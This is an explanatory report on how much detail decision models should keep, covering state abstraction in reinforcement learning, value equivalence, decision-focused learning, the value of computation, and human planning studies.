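### Approximating an ideal reasoner

Philosophers disagree about what an ideal implies for people who fall short of it, and the disagreement is partly about what "approximating" means. Daoust distinguishes copying an ideal's features from getting as close as possible to its value. For example, the ideal party has 100 guests and enough cake for them all. If nobody comes, making cake for 100 copies one more feature of the ideal party but only wastes cake.

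Schwarz's blog post *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best* defends a limited version of approximation. If we describe the options by things that are good in themselves, each adds separately to the total, and more of each is always better, then the best achievable option is plausibly also the closest to the ideal. This seems right, but mainly because closeness measured this way is nearly the same as value. His argument doesn't help someone decide which details to add to a model, because details are useful only for the decisions they lead to, and their effects on those decisions interact.

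In *Should I Pretend I'm Perfect?*, Julia Staffel (2017) argues that people who reason imperfectly don't always get the best results by forming degrees of belief according to the rules that suit a perfect reasoner. But in her later book, *Unsettled Thoughts*, she argues that they should still try to approximate ideal rationality, as the review *Settling the Unsettled* explains.

These positions are compatible, because the book's argument concerns particular ways of getting closer to the ideal. One requirement of ideal rationality is coherence, meaning that a person's probabilities fit together. Konek's *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* summarizes Staffel's result that anyone with incoherent beliefs has some way of moving toward coherence that is certain to make the beliefs more accurate and to reduce how much the person would lose on a set of bets that can't win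 overall. Konek thinks the argument needs a small adjustment.

For example, suppose someone gives a 60% probability to rain and a 60% probability to no rain. They would pay 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it rains and 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it doesn't, so they would lose 20 cents whatever the weather. If they lower both probabilities to 50%, their beliefs become coherent and the sure loss disappears. The total squared error also falls from 0.52 to 0.50, whether or not it rains. Lowering only the probability of rain, to 40%, would make their beliefs coherent too, but the squared error would rise to 0.72 if it rained.

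## What should a model keep, and what can it leave out?

A driver on the way to work reaches one of four junctions and must choose between the highway and a back road. The table shows how many minutes the rest of the trip takes.

| | Highway | Back road |
|---|---|---|
| Junction 1 | 30 | 40 |
| Junction 2 | 30 (10 to a toll booth, then 20) | 40 |
| Junction 3 | 30 | 55 |
| Junction 4 | 45 | 60 |

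The highway is faster from all four junctions, so a model can treat them as one if it only has to pick a road, but it must keep them separate if it has to predict each trip in detail.

### Five rules for merging states

In *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) rank five rules for merging the states of a Markov decision process, from strictest to loosest.

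| Rule | A program may merge two states if | Junctions merged |
|---|---|---|
| Same dynamics | each action gives the same immediate reward and the same chance of reaching each group of next states | None |
| Same values under every policy | each action has the same value, however the decision-maker acts afterward | 1 and 2 |
| Same best values | each action has the same value if the decision-maker acts optimally afterward | 1 and 2 |
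| Same best action and value | the same action is best in both, with the same value | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Same best action | the same action is best in both | All four |

Junctions 1 and 2 have different dynamics because the highway from Junction 2 reaches a toll booth after 10 minutes. But each road takes the same total time from both junctions, and the driver has no more choices on the way, so the junctions' values match under every policy. If the back road from Junction 2 also had a wrong turning that added 20 minutes, the best values would still match, because a driver who always chose well would still arrive in 40 minutes. But the values would no longer match under every policy, because a driver who took the wrong turning would need 60 minutes.

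*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) summarizes the proof by Li and colleagues that all of these rules are lossless except "same best action". Merging Junctions 1, 2 and 3 distorts only the time for the back road, which the driver never takes. Merging all four also distorts the time for the highway. This doesn't change the driver's choice at the junction, but it can change an earlier choice. Suppose the driver lives 10 minutes from Junction 1 and 5 minutes from Junction 4, and the whole trip takes 40 minutes through Junction 1 and 50 through Junction 4. In the merged model, the rest of the trip takes equally long from both junctions, so the driver heads for Junction 4 because it is nearer, and arrives 10 minutes later than necessary.

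Even the strictest rule can shrink a model considerably. In an example from *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, an agent walks down a wide, empty hallway to an exit at the far end, so it only needs to know how far it still has to go. If the hallway is 10 squares wide and 50 long, keeping only that distance reduces 500 states to 50.

*Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025) qualifies one part of the ordering by showing that states with the same dynamics can have different values under a policy that reacts to details the model leaves out. For example, two mornings at Junction 1 might differ only in the color of the car ahead, but a driver who follows red cars wherever they go will take longer on one of them. The guarantee about the best policy still holds, because that policy doesn't need to depend on the color.

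Exact matches are rare, so programs often merge states that are only similar and accept a limited loss. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* calculates a limit on that loss when the merged states have similar best values. Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction*, warn that a program that treats each group as a single state can end up with a policy far from the best, because what happens next may depend on which state in the group it is in. According to *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* (2025), most methods of merging states lack a theoretical guarantee that they preserve the best policy, especially when a program learns the groups itself.

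### Getting the values right

A model can also keep every state but be wrong about which states follow which. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, work out when such mistakes are harmless. Planning programs often begin with a function v that gives every state a provisional value, and improve it by looking one step ahead. Under a given policy, the new value of a state is the expected value of

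r + γv(s′),

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. Two models are "value equivalent" for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions if they give the same result in every state, for every policy and function in those sets.

For example, suppose an action leads to state X or state Z with equal probability, and v is 10 for X, 10 for Y and 4 for Z. The expected value of the next state is 7. A model that predicts Y in place of X is wrong half the time but also gives 7, so for this function it is as good as a perfect model. If we add a second function that is 10 for X and 0 for Y, the model gets that function's expected value wrong.

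Each new function therefore rules out more models. A model with 100 states and 4 actions has 39,600 transition probabilities that can vary freely. If the policies cover all four actions and no function is a weighted sum of the others, requiring the right result for 10 functions leaves at most 36,000 of those probabilities free. Requiring it for 100 functions leaves none free, so only the perfect model remains.

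Value equivalence is most useful when the perfect model is too complex to learn. Grimm and colleagues prove that ordinary training, which selects the model that makes the observed data most probable, can miss a value-equivalent model even when one is available. The program then uses its limited capacity to predict details that don't affect the values.

In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) remove the need to choose functions by requiring only that the model give the correct value of each policy in the chosen set. Many models can meet this requirement even if the set contains every policy. For instance, a model can be completely wrong about the background of an image if the background has no effect on rewards. Any model that gives the correct value of every policy involving no random choices leads to the best policy.

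That is still a demanding requirement, because a problem with ten states and two actions has 1,024 such policies. Leaving out even one can spoil the result if it is the only optimal policy and the model undervalues it. Correct values aren't always necessary. Model B in the first table of this report led to the right choice without them, but they would have prevented its mistake when a new option appeared.

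The theory also helps explain MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play board games and Atari video games. Its model predicts rewards and values, and doesn't have to reproduce the next screen. Under mild assumptions, Grimm and colleagues show that MuZero's training reduces an upper limit on the error in the policies' values. A training change based on the theory produced a small but significant improvement on the Atari games.

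### Deciding how much to learn

Sometimes even a value-equivalent model is too complex to learn. In *Deciding What to Model*, Arumugam and Van Roy (2022) propose that the agent should then aim to learn a compressed version of its environment. They modify posterior sampling, a standard method in which the agent draws one possible environment at random from its current beliefs before each attempt at a task, or episode. The agent acts optimally for that environment, then updates its beliefs. It keeps learning until it has identified the true environment, including details that hardly affect the reward. In their version, the agent compresses the sampled environment and acts optimally for the compressed one.

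Information theory gives the best possible compression. Let D be the permitted distortion, which here is the average squared value of the largest mistake in a one-step update. Let R(D) be the least information about the true environment that a model must contain to stay within that limit. Over K episodes of H steps each, with rewards between 0 and 1, the agent's total expected regret is at most

√(Γ × K × R(D)) + 2KH√D.

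The first term limits the regret from learning the target, and the second limits the regret from using an imperfect target. Γ is an upper limit on the ratio of an episode's squared expected regret to the information the agent gains from that episode.

Suppose each episode has H = 10 steps and Γ is 100, consistent with Arumugam and Van Roy's suggestion that Γ may be about H². An exact target then requires 100 units of information (a unit is about 1.4 bits), while a target with errors of about 0.01 in each update requires 25.

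| Episodes | Limit on regret, exact target | Limit on regret, compressed target |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,162 | 1,581 + 200 = 1,781 |
| 62,500 | 25,000 | 12,500 + 12,500 = 25,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 + 200,000 = 250,000 |

The compressed target has the better guarantee when the agent has little time to learn, but the exact target has the better one if the agent will use what it learns for long enough. The formula can also start from a limit on how much information the agent can retain, in which case D is the smallest distortion possible within that limit.

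Many details that are too small to matter individually can matter together. Arumugam and Van Roy give the example of an agent that faces many problems at once, where the reward from problem n is at most 1/n. They suggest that the agent could ignore all but the first few problems because the rest contribute so little. But with 1,000 problems, the last 900 account for up to 31% of the maximum total reward. If the limit were 1/n², they would account for only about 0.5%.

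The theory has two larger gaps. The guarantee assumes that a limit Γ exists, but the paper leaves the proof to later work. The agent also needs beliefs about the full environment to decide how to compress it, so the method reduces how much the agent has to learn from experience but not necessarily how much it has to compute. Arumugam and Van Roy say that how to apply the method to large problems is an open question.

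### Fitting a model to one decision

For a single decision, we can judge a model by the choice it leads to. Suppose an engineer believes there is a 95% chance that a reactor is at about 300°C and a 5% chance that it is overheating at about 600°C. Shutting it down costs $1 million, and leaving an overheating reactor on costs $100 million. Leaving the reactor on therefore has an expected cost of $5 million, so the engineer should shut it down.

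In real problems, such beliefs often involve too many variables to calculate with, so a program replaces them with something simpler, such as a single bell curve. A common method picks the curve that best fits the most likely temperatures, around 300°C. Under that curve, overheating has almost no chance of happening, so the engineer leaves the reactor on. A curve centered on 300°C with a standard deviation of 100°C describes the temperature badly, but it gives a 2.3% chance that the temperature is above 500°C. If the engineer counts that as overheating, leaving the reactor on seems to cost $2.3 million, and the engineer correctly shuts it down.

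In *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian* (2011), Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani argue that a program should take the losses into account when choosing its approximation as well as its action. They tried this on a standard method for sorting cases into classes, and it improved the results when one kind of mistake carried a larger loss than the other.

Decision-focused learning applies the same idea to forecasts. Suppose the back road always takes 40 minutes, while the highway time depends on traffic. An analyst forecasts the highway time with a straight line.

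| Traffic level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True highway time | 20 | 25 | 30 | 125 |
| Forecast from the best-fitting line | 2 | 34 | 66 | 98 |
| Forecast from another line | 15 | 25 | 35 | 45 |

The best-fitting line has the lowest possible average squared error, but a driver who relies on it takes the back road at level 3 and wastes 10 minutes. The other line's average squared error is more than two and a half times as large, yet a driver who relies on it takes the faster road at every level.

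Finding such a line automatically is difficult. A small change in the forecast usually has no effect on the decision, so a training program can't use regret to determine which way to adjust the line. "Smart 'Predict, then Optimize'", by Adam Elmachtoub and Paul Grigas, replaces regret with an upper limit on it that responds to small changes in the forecast.

The problem arises partly because the model is a straight line. An analyst who used a curve of the right shape could fit it to the data in the ordinary way and lose nothing. In 2022, Yichun Hu, Nathan Kallus and Xiaojie Mao published a proof that, when costs are linear and the forecasting model can represent the truth, ordinary fitting can be better than training on regret, because its regret shrinks faster as data accumulate. A nearly correct forecast leads to mistakes only between options that are almost equally good, so those mistakes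 do little harm. Training on regret alone also ignores much of the information in the data about the costs themselves.

In 2023, Elmachtoub, Henry Lam and colleagues found the same for a broad class of nonlinear problems. With enough data, fitting the model first does better if the model can represent the truth, and decision-focused training does better if it can't. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (2025) adds that fitting first can still do better if the model is only slightly wrong. Decision-focused training is therefore most useful for models that are clearly too simple.

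### Finding out what matters

These methods can be circular, because a program often has to solve the full problem before it can tell which states to merge. Comparing dynamics avoids this but merges the fewest states. Even then, finding the best grouping may take too long. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* cites a proof that finding the grouping that compresses a problem the most is NP-hard.

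Decision-focused learning has a similar difficulty. To calculate regret on past trips, the analyst needs to know how long both roads would have taken each day, but the driver has times only for the road they took.

A program can partly avoid this circularity by improving its model and its values together. Suppose it has only a rough estimate of a policy's values, and its model gives the right result for that estimate over 20 steps. Grimm and colleagues prove that, with γ = 0.9, the model's 20-step prediction of the policy's true values is then off by at most 24% of the error in the estimate. A program can therefore start with poor values and use them to train a better model, provided the values keep improving too.

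Another option is to choose from a list of groupings, but someone, usually an expert, has to supply a good list. Starre and colleagues describe methods that make this choice, including one that accounts for the amount of data available, so it can pick a coarse grouping when data are scarce and a finer one later.

The work is also easier to justify if its results can be reused. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, gives an algorithm for carrying groupings over from one problem to another. A driver who has learned on one commute that the color of the car ahead doesn't matter needn't relearn it on another.

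### When the goal changes

A model built for one goal may fail at another, as happened in Wang and colleagues' grid when a previously irrelevant color began to mark the safe goal. Changing a single cost can also make a model fail. If the cost of shutting down the reactor rises from $1 million to $3 million, the engineer should still shut it down, because leaving it on has an expected cost of $5 million. But the wide bell curve gives an expected cost of only $2.3 million, so an engineer who relies on it leaves the reactor on. The curve, though sufficient for the original decision, doesn't preserve the 5% probability that the new one requires.

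One remedy is to plan for a range of goals from the start. *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* develops groupings of states with guarantees that cover a distribution of tasks instead of a single one. This helps a courier whose deliveries vary from day to day in familiar ways, but the guarantees don't extend to a new kind of job.

A model that has to serve more goals can leave out less. Each goal adds policies and values that the model has to get right, and Grimm and colleagues' first theorem shows that enough of these requirements can rule out every model except the perfect one.

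### Agents with many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result about the agent itself. They consider an agent that can see the full state of its environment and can get from any state to any other. Its goals are sequences of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. From the agent's choices alone, an observer can then estimate the probability p of any transition with an error of at most

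√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof gives the agent either-or goals. For example, the agent might have to commit to an action succeeding either at most 3 times in 10 attempts or more than 3 times. Its choice indicates which is more likely, and repeating this with other numbers in place of 3 narrows down the action's probability of success.

If p is 50%, δ is 0.1 and n is 51, the error is at most 10.5 percentage points. If n is 501, it is at most 3.3 points. An agent that can pursue long enough sequences of goals must have learned a lot about its environment, even if it does only half as well as the best possible agent.

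Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for these agents. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

This is a serious objection to building a very simple model for a very versatile agent, but the theorem still allows some simplification. For a transition with a probability of 1%, δ = 0.1 and n = 51, the limit on the error is 2.1 percentage points, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may know nothing about such rare events. A second theorem shows that an agent whose goals concern only the immediate result of its next action can act optimally without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. And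 if every goal concerns the driver's location, and building facades don't affect traffic, we can apply the first theorem to a map without facades, so the driver needs accurate information about the roads but none about the facades.

The theorem also concerns agents that can respond to many different goals. An agent with a fixed routine may need a much smaller model. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. The environment contains a hidden bit, 0 or 1. One action resets it at random and the other leaves it alone, and after each action the agent gets an unreliable reading of the bit. The agent could leave the bit alone for any number of turns, and each new reading can change the probability that it is 1, so a model that covers everything the agent might do needs infinitely many states. If the agent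 always resets the bit after leaving it alone once or twice, only a few of these probabilities arise, and a finite model is enough to predict what will happen.

### Summaries that serve many purposes

In *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, John Wentworth suggests that a small model might be enough even for an agent with many goals, because some summaries answer many different questions. A physicist can predict the pressure of a gas very precisely from a few quantities, such as the number of particles and their average energy, without knowing anything about individual particles. A street map with 1,000 junctions and 2,000 stretches of road needs to store only 2,000 lengths, but a driver can use it to find the shortest route between any of the 499,500 pairs of junctions.

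This is compatible with the theorem from Richens and colleagues, because the map is accurate about the roads. It is small because the same few facts are useful for many trips. But it wouldn't help a truck driver who needs to know which bridges can bear 10 tonnes, so the argument holds only if new goals are similar enough to old ones.

A summary can also become less accurate because people use it. If a traffic map sends every driver down the same quiet road, that road fills up. Wentworth suggests the mapmakers could divide drivers at random among several routes.

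Wentworth says the essay explains an intuition without trying to prove it. It lists several problems a theory of abstraction would have to solve, including how to tell which questions a map can answer reliably, and how to discard as much information as possible while still answering a given set of questions. In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and David Lorell later proved that, under certain conditions, two agents that make the same predictions can translate one agent's summaries into the other's. That could help explain why different people find the same summaries useful, but it doesn't show that those summaries contain enough information for good decisions.

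## How much detail is worth computing, and how do people choose it?

A company has to launch one of two products. A successful launch earns $3,600 and a failed one earns nothing. The old product succeeds half the time. The new one succeeds either one time in three or two times in three, and the company considers these equally likely, so both products have an expected value of $1,800. The company can simulate as many launches of the new product as it likes, for $20 each.

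The general rule is to keep computing, or keep adding detail to a model, only while the expected improvement in the decision outweighs the resources it uses. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces this idea to two 1968 papers, one by James Matheson and one by I. J. Good, who wanted to use it to control a chess program's search. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later formalized it. In their definition, given in *Learning to select computations* (2017), the value of a computation is the expected improvement in the decision from doing it and then continuing in the best way, minus a penalty for all the computing involved.

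If the company's first simulation succeeds, the new product's expected value rises to $2,000, and the company launches it. If the simulation fails, the company launches the old product, which is worth $1,800. The average is $1,900, so a simulation that costs $20 raises the expected value of the decision by $100.

After a success, one more simulation seems worthless because neither result would give the company a reason to switch. Another success would only confirm the choice, and a failure would make the products look equal again. Several more simulations together, however, might give the company a reason to switch. The table shows what happens if the company keeps simulating until successes outnumber failures, or failures outnumber successes, by a given number.

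| Lead at which the company stops | Average number of simulations | Average improvement | Average cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $100 | $20 | $80 |
| 2 | 3.6 | $180 | $72 | $108 |
| 3 | 7 | $233 | $140 | $93 |
| 4 | 10.6 | $265 | $212 | $53 |

The company should stop at a lead of two. Hay and colleagues, whose example this adapts, prove that looking only one step ahead never leads to too much computing but often leads to too little. They also prove that the average number of computations under the best rule is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. Here, knowing the new product's true success rate would be worth $300, so the best rule runs at most 15 simulations on average.

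That limit applies only to the average. About once in 660 cases, the company sees eight successes and eight failures. It has then spent $320, more than perfect information was ever worth, but it knows exactly as much about the new product as it did at the start, so it should still buy another simulation.

The value of a computation also depends on the other options, so a new option alone can make a detail worth modelling. In another example from Hay and colleagues, Option 1 is worth either −1.5 or 1.5, Option 2 is worth either 0.25 or 1.75, and finding out either value reduces the payoff by 0.2. If a third option is worth 0, the decision-maker should investigate Option 1. Option 2 already looks best and would still look best at 0.25, so learning its value wouldn't change the choice. If the third option is worth 0.9, the decision-maker should investigate Option 2 first, because the third option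 would be the better choice if Option 2 turned out to be worth 0.25.

The main drawback of computing longer is often the delay. *Computational Limits*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, illustrates this with an "anytime" algorithm, which always has an answer ready and improves it as it runs. In their graph, the answer improves in jumps, while each unit of waiting subtracts the same amount from its value. The agent does best to think for about 2.5 units of time and then act. After 4.3 units, it would have done better to act on its first guess. These numbers are only illustrative, and Poole and Mackworth note that the penalty for waiting rarely grows at a constant rate. It usually depends on deadlines, which the agent may not know.

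### Deciding how long to think

An agent seldom knows how much further thinking will help, and estimating this takes time too. Working out the table above probably cost more than $20 of someone's time. The company could have first asked whether the table was worth making, but answering that would have taken more work. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, calls this the regress problem, in which every attempt to allow for the limits of thinking creates another decision about how to think.

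One response is to spend only a little computation on choosing what to compute. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that finding the best sequence of computations is intractable. A program that tries to choose its computations perfectly may do worse than one that doesn't choose them at all, because it uses more computation to reach the same decision. A program that estimates only the immediate benefit of each computation can do better than both.

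In 1971, Good proposed "type II rationality", the standard of maximizing expected utility after allowing for the cost of deliberation. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), argue that this is too demanding if it applies to each decision separately. A chess program with ten seconds per move would have to examine whichever lines of play lead to the best move it could find in that time, and identifying those lines is often harder than the original problem. They acknowledge that Good may have meant something less strict.

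The cost is easier to justify when one rule serves many decisions. Suppose the company spends $500 to work out that it should stop at a lead of two instead of one. The better rule gains $28 more per launch, so it pays for itself after 18 launches.

A computer can sometimes work out the rule with very little computation. Hay and colleagues consider a choice between an option with a known chance of success and one whose chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If each simulation costs a thousandth of the prize, they prove that the best rule never uses more than 247 simulations. A program therefore has to consider only about 31,000 combinations of successes and failures, and can then reuse the results.

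People and institutions also settle in advance how they will decide. According to *Decisions about Decisions*, they adopt rules, delegate, take small steps, or pick an option without weighing the alternatives. A rule takes effort to set up but little to apply, while delegating passes the effort to someone else.

Russell and Subramanian go further and judge the whole program instead of its individual decisions. A program is "bounded optimal" if no other program on the same machine would do better in the same environment. This ends the regress, because any time the program spends deciding how to compute already counts against its results. A bounded optimal program doesn't have to prove that it is the best, and it can still make mistakes, just as a company that stops at a lead of two launches the worse product a fifth of the time.

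The difficult work then falls to the designer, who has to find the program and know what situations it will face. Russell and Subramanian show how to do this for a simple class of machines, using an automated mail-sorting facility as their example. Davis adds that the search should cover ways of representing a problem as well as ways of solving it, because the best choice of each depends on the other.

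### Small worlds

All these calculations take place inside a model. The statistician Leonard Savage set out much of modern decision theory in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), but he accepted that nobody could apply the theory to a whole life at once. People instead isolate a "small world", a simplified problem with a few possible circumstances and outcomes.

For example, a family rates a picnic at 10 if the day is dry and 0 if it rains, and a museum at 6 in any weather. With a 70% chance of a dry day, the picnic has an expected value of 7, so they choose it. But half of all dry days are very hot, and they would rate a picnic in the heat at 4. The picnic's true expected value is 0.35 × 10 + 0.35 × 4 = 4.9, so the museum is the better choice.

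Nothing in the family's calculation reveals the mistake, because the probabilities add up to 1 and the family picks the option with the higher expected value. They can find the mistake only by splitting "dry" into two cases, and the larger model might contain a similar mistake. Savage knew of no general criterion for choosing a small world and thought the choice was a matter of judgment and experience.

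The company's stopping rule has the same weakness, because it is the best rule only if the simulator is right about the new product.

### Deciding when the consequences are unknowable

Some consequences are too uncertain to include in any small world. Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, start from the view that most of an action's expected value usually lies in its effects on the distant future. Getting up early instead of sleeping in might affect people for generations, but we have no idea whether the effects would be good or bad. If we had to weigh them, we might be unable to choose, or might have to spend years on a model to make even this small decision.

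They argue that precise probabilities don't solve this, because the choice could depend on whether getting up has a 10⁻¹⁶ or a 10⁻¹⁴ chance of preventing a catastrophe, and people can't tell such numbers apart. Using a wide range of probabilities instead leads to other problems. Almost any action is acceptable if only one probability in the range has to support it, and almost none is if all of them have to.

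Thorstad and Mogensen therefore ask how people should decide, rather than which option is best. Someone with a billion dollars to give away should gather a lot of evidence and model the long-term effects in detail. Someone with $500 should hand the decision to a larger organization or, if that isn't possible, use a rough model. Someone deciding whether to get up should gather no evidence and think only about the short term.

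There are two arguments for using heuristics, which are simple rules that ignore some of the information. The first is that more thinking eventually takes more time and effort than the improvement is worth. The second is that ignoring information can make predictions more accurate, because it can reduce variance by more than it increases bias. This is why the heuristic take-the-best can predict better than regression. A model of the distant future would need many variables, and errors in estimating their effects could make its predictions worse than a simpler model's.

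The argument about effort works if thinking about the distant future doesn't improve the choice at all, but when the stakes are this high, even a tiny improvement matters. If an hour's thought raised the chance of choosing correctly by one in a billion, and the right choice were worth a trillion hours, that hour would have an expected value of 1,000 hours. Thorstad and Mogensen themselves deny that ignoring such tiny chances solves the problem.

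The argument about variance is also weaker here than it was for the farmer, who could leave out sunshine because its effect was small. Here the omitted effects are, by assumption, most of what matters. Leaving them out could still be right if any estimate of them would be even further off, but we can't test this because, as Thorstad and Mogensen say, we have never observed the long-term effects of getting up early.

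A critic might add that a way of deciding is good only if it tends to have good results, so anyone clueless about results must be clueless about ways of deciding too. Thorstad and Mogensen reply that an irrational way of deciding can still lead to the right choice, as when an investor buys the right shares because of voices in his head. That is true, but it doesn't show that we can recognize a good way of deciding while knowing nothing about its results. Their case depends heavily on our agreeing with their verdicts about the three examples. Most people probably will, but someone who believes that the distant future matters most could reject the verdict about getting up.

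### How people simplify a maze

People usually choose what to think about without calculating anything. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, which appeared in *Nature* in 2022, tested whether they still pick the right details. Participants moved a circle to a goal on an 11 × 11 grid with a cross-shaped wall in the center and seven other obstacles. The theory, called value-guided construal, gives each simplified version c of the maze a score:

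VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c).

VOR is the "value of representation", and π_c is the best plan for the simplified maze. U is that plan's score in the real maze, where each step subtracts 1 point, and C is the number of obstacles included. Suppose the best route takes 14 steps and only one obstacle affects it. Including just that obstacle gives a VOR of −14 − 1 = −15, and including all seven gives −14 − 7 = −21. If the simplified maze leaves out all seven, the circle could run into the obstacle and get stuck, which would make the VOR far lower.

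The theory predicted which obstacles people noticed, remembered and uncovered in a series of maze experiments. In the first, 161 people solved 12 mazes and rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. In the second, 162 people had to plan in advance because the obstacles disappeared after the first move. The third, with 156 people, used mazes in which some obstacles mattered to the plan but were far from the best route. Half of these participants rated their awareness, and the other half had to remember where the obstacles had been. In further experiments, participants had to uncover each obstacle with the mouse.

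Ho and colleagues tested whether people simply remember the obstacles that stand out or that they pass. They showed the third experiment's mazes to 88 people merely as patterns, and had another 80 follow a marked route that required no planning. The theory still helped explain what the planners remembered after the researchers accounted for what these two groups remembered. They also compared the theory with ten other predictors, such as an obstacle's distance from the route, and it was one of the two that contributed most on all nine measures.

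The experiments don't show that simplifying made anyone's plans better, because the theory assumes that considering each obstacle takes mental effort. Ho and colleagues also leave the question of how people find the right simplification to later research. Their program made a plan for each of the 128 possible combinations of obstacles and tested it in the full maze, which is far more work than planning once with all seven obstacles.

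In *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) suggest that people simplify while they plan. Their model starts with only the circle, the goal and the central wall. It simulates a route, adds an obstacle when the route is about to hit one, and may later drop that obstacle from memory.

| Ho and colleagues' data | Correlation with just-in-time model | Correlation with value-guided construal |
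|---|---|---|
| Remembering obstacles | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Uncovering obstacles, first experiment | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Uncovering obstacles, second experiment | 0.95 | 0.74 |

Chen and colleagues also compared the methods on 40 random mazes by route length, amount of computation and number of obstacles included. The just-in-time model did best under most assumptions about how much each measure should count. When computation counted heavily but keeping obstacles in mind counted little, it was better to include them all.

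This method avoids the regress because the imagined route determines what to look at next, so people don't have to decide beforehand what to include. It works in the mazes because obstacles matter only when the route comes close to them, and because the whole maze stays in view, so people can check any part when they need to. A driver who planned this way might not think about a closed bridge at the far end of the road until it was too late to take another road.

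People also include details that don't matter. Da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026), in *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, reanalyzed some of the same data and ran a new experiment that tracked eye movements. People were more aware of an obstacle if they were aware of the ones next to it, even after the researchers accounted for the predictions of value-guided construal. People's awareness matched those predictions more closely when the relevant obstacles were all on one side of the maze. This suggests that people select areas to attend to as well as individual obstacles, though the effect varied considerably between people.

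Mazes are also much simpler than most real problems. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), which extends the theory to driving, notes that earlier work used simple tasks to keep the experiments tightly controlled. A driver who thinks only about the car they are overtaking could hit another car in the passing lane.

### Students against models in a fishery

People do worse when the important details are harder to see. In *Human judgment vs. theoretical models for the management of ecological resources*, Holden and Ellner (2016) had students manage simulated fisheries in an online game. Each year, the students chose a catch and then saw how many fish remained. A computer later played the same games, with the same good and bad years, using models whose parameters it had to estimate from past catches. The table shows the profits for salmon as a share of what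 the best policy would earn if the true parameters were known.

| Who or what set the catch | Average share of the best policy's profit |
|---|---|
| Students | 63.6% |
| Simplified model that ignores the ages of the fish | 72.3% |
| Correct model | 98.4% |

(Pacific Standard's *Sometimes, Even Bad Models Make Better Decisions Than People* gives 78.9% for the simplified model. In Holden and Ellner's manuscript, that is the correct model's result in its worst game.)

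The simplified model couldn't distinguish young salmon from adults, and that difference mattered a great deal. A ton of two-year-old salmon left in the sea becomes about 1.4 tons of adults a year later, so the best policy is to catch only adults. The simplified model caught both in proportion to their numbers. Most students caught more young fish than adults, although they could see the two groups separately. The simplified model beat all but 58 of the 172 students, but in its worst games it left too few fish to breed, the fishery collapsed, and it earned less than the worst student.

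In a second game, the students managed herring in a simulation that didn't divide the fish by age. They earned 65.4% of the profit from the best policy, constant escapement, which here meant leaving 2,049 tons in the sea each year. Only 30 of the 198 students came closest to this kind of policy, while 129 caught roughly the same fraction of the herring each year and 39 caught roughly the same amount.

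In more than 40% of the herring games, one of the correct model's two main estimates was still off by over 25% at the end. Even so, the model often earned more than the student. It did badly mainly when conditions varied a lot and the student had left a similar number of fish every year during practice, so the data showed little about how stocks of other sizes would grow.

The students were playing for a place on a leaderboard, not for money or grades. Only two said they had experience in fisheries management, so the results compare models with beginners, not with professional managers. The correct model for salmon also had an unusual advantage, because Holden and Ellner gave the computer the exact equations that ran the game and it had to estimate only three numbers.

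## What do weather services, power grids and city planners do in practice?

A weather forecast for tomorrow is useless if it takes two days to compute. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies forecasts to national weather services, runs its models several times a day. According to ECMWF (2026), the runs must follow a strict schedule, with enough spare capacity for urgent reruns. Its forecasters therefore have to decide how best to use a fixed amount of computing time.

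A physical weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses the equations of fluid flow to calculate how the air in each box changes from one short time step to the next. Smaller boxes capture more of the weather. But halving their width gives four times as many boxes and usually requires time steps half as long, so a one-hour run would take about eight hours.

### Less exact arithmetic

ECMWF's model used to store each number in double precision, which uses 64 bits and gives about 16 significant digits. Nobody can measure temperature or wind nearly that precisely. *What Bloats Your Floats?* (2026) cites a finding that key atmospheric variables contain only 7 to 12 bits of real information, enough to distinguish 128 to 4,096 values.

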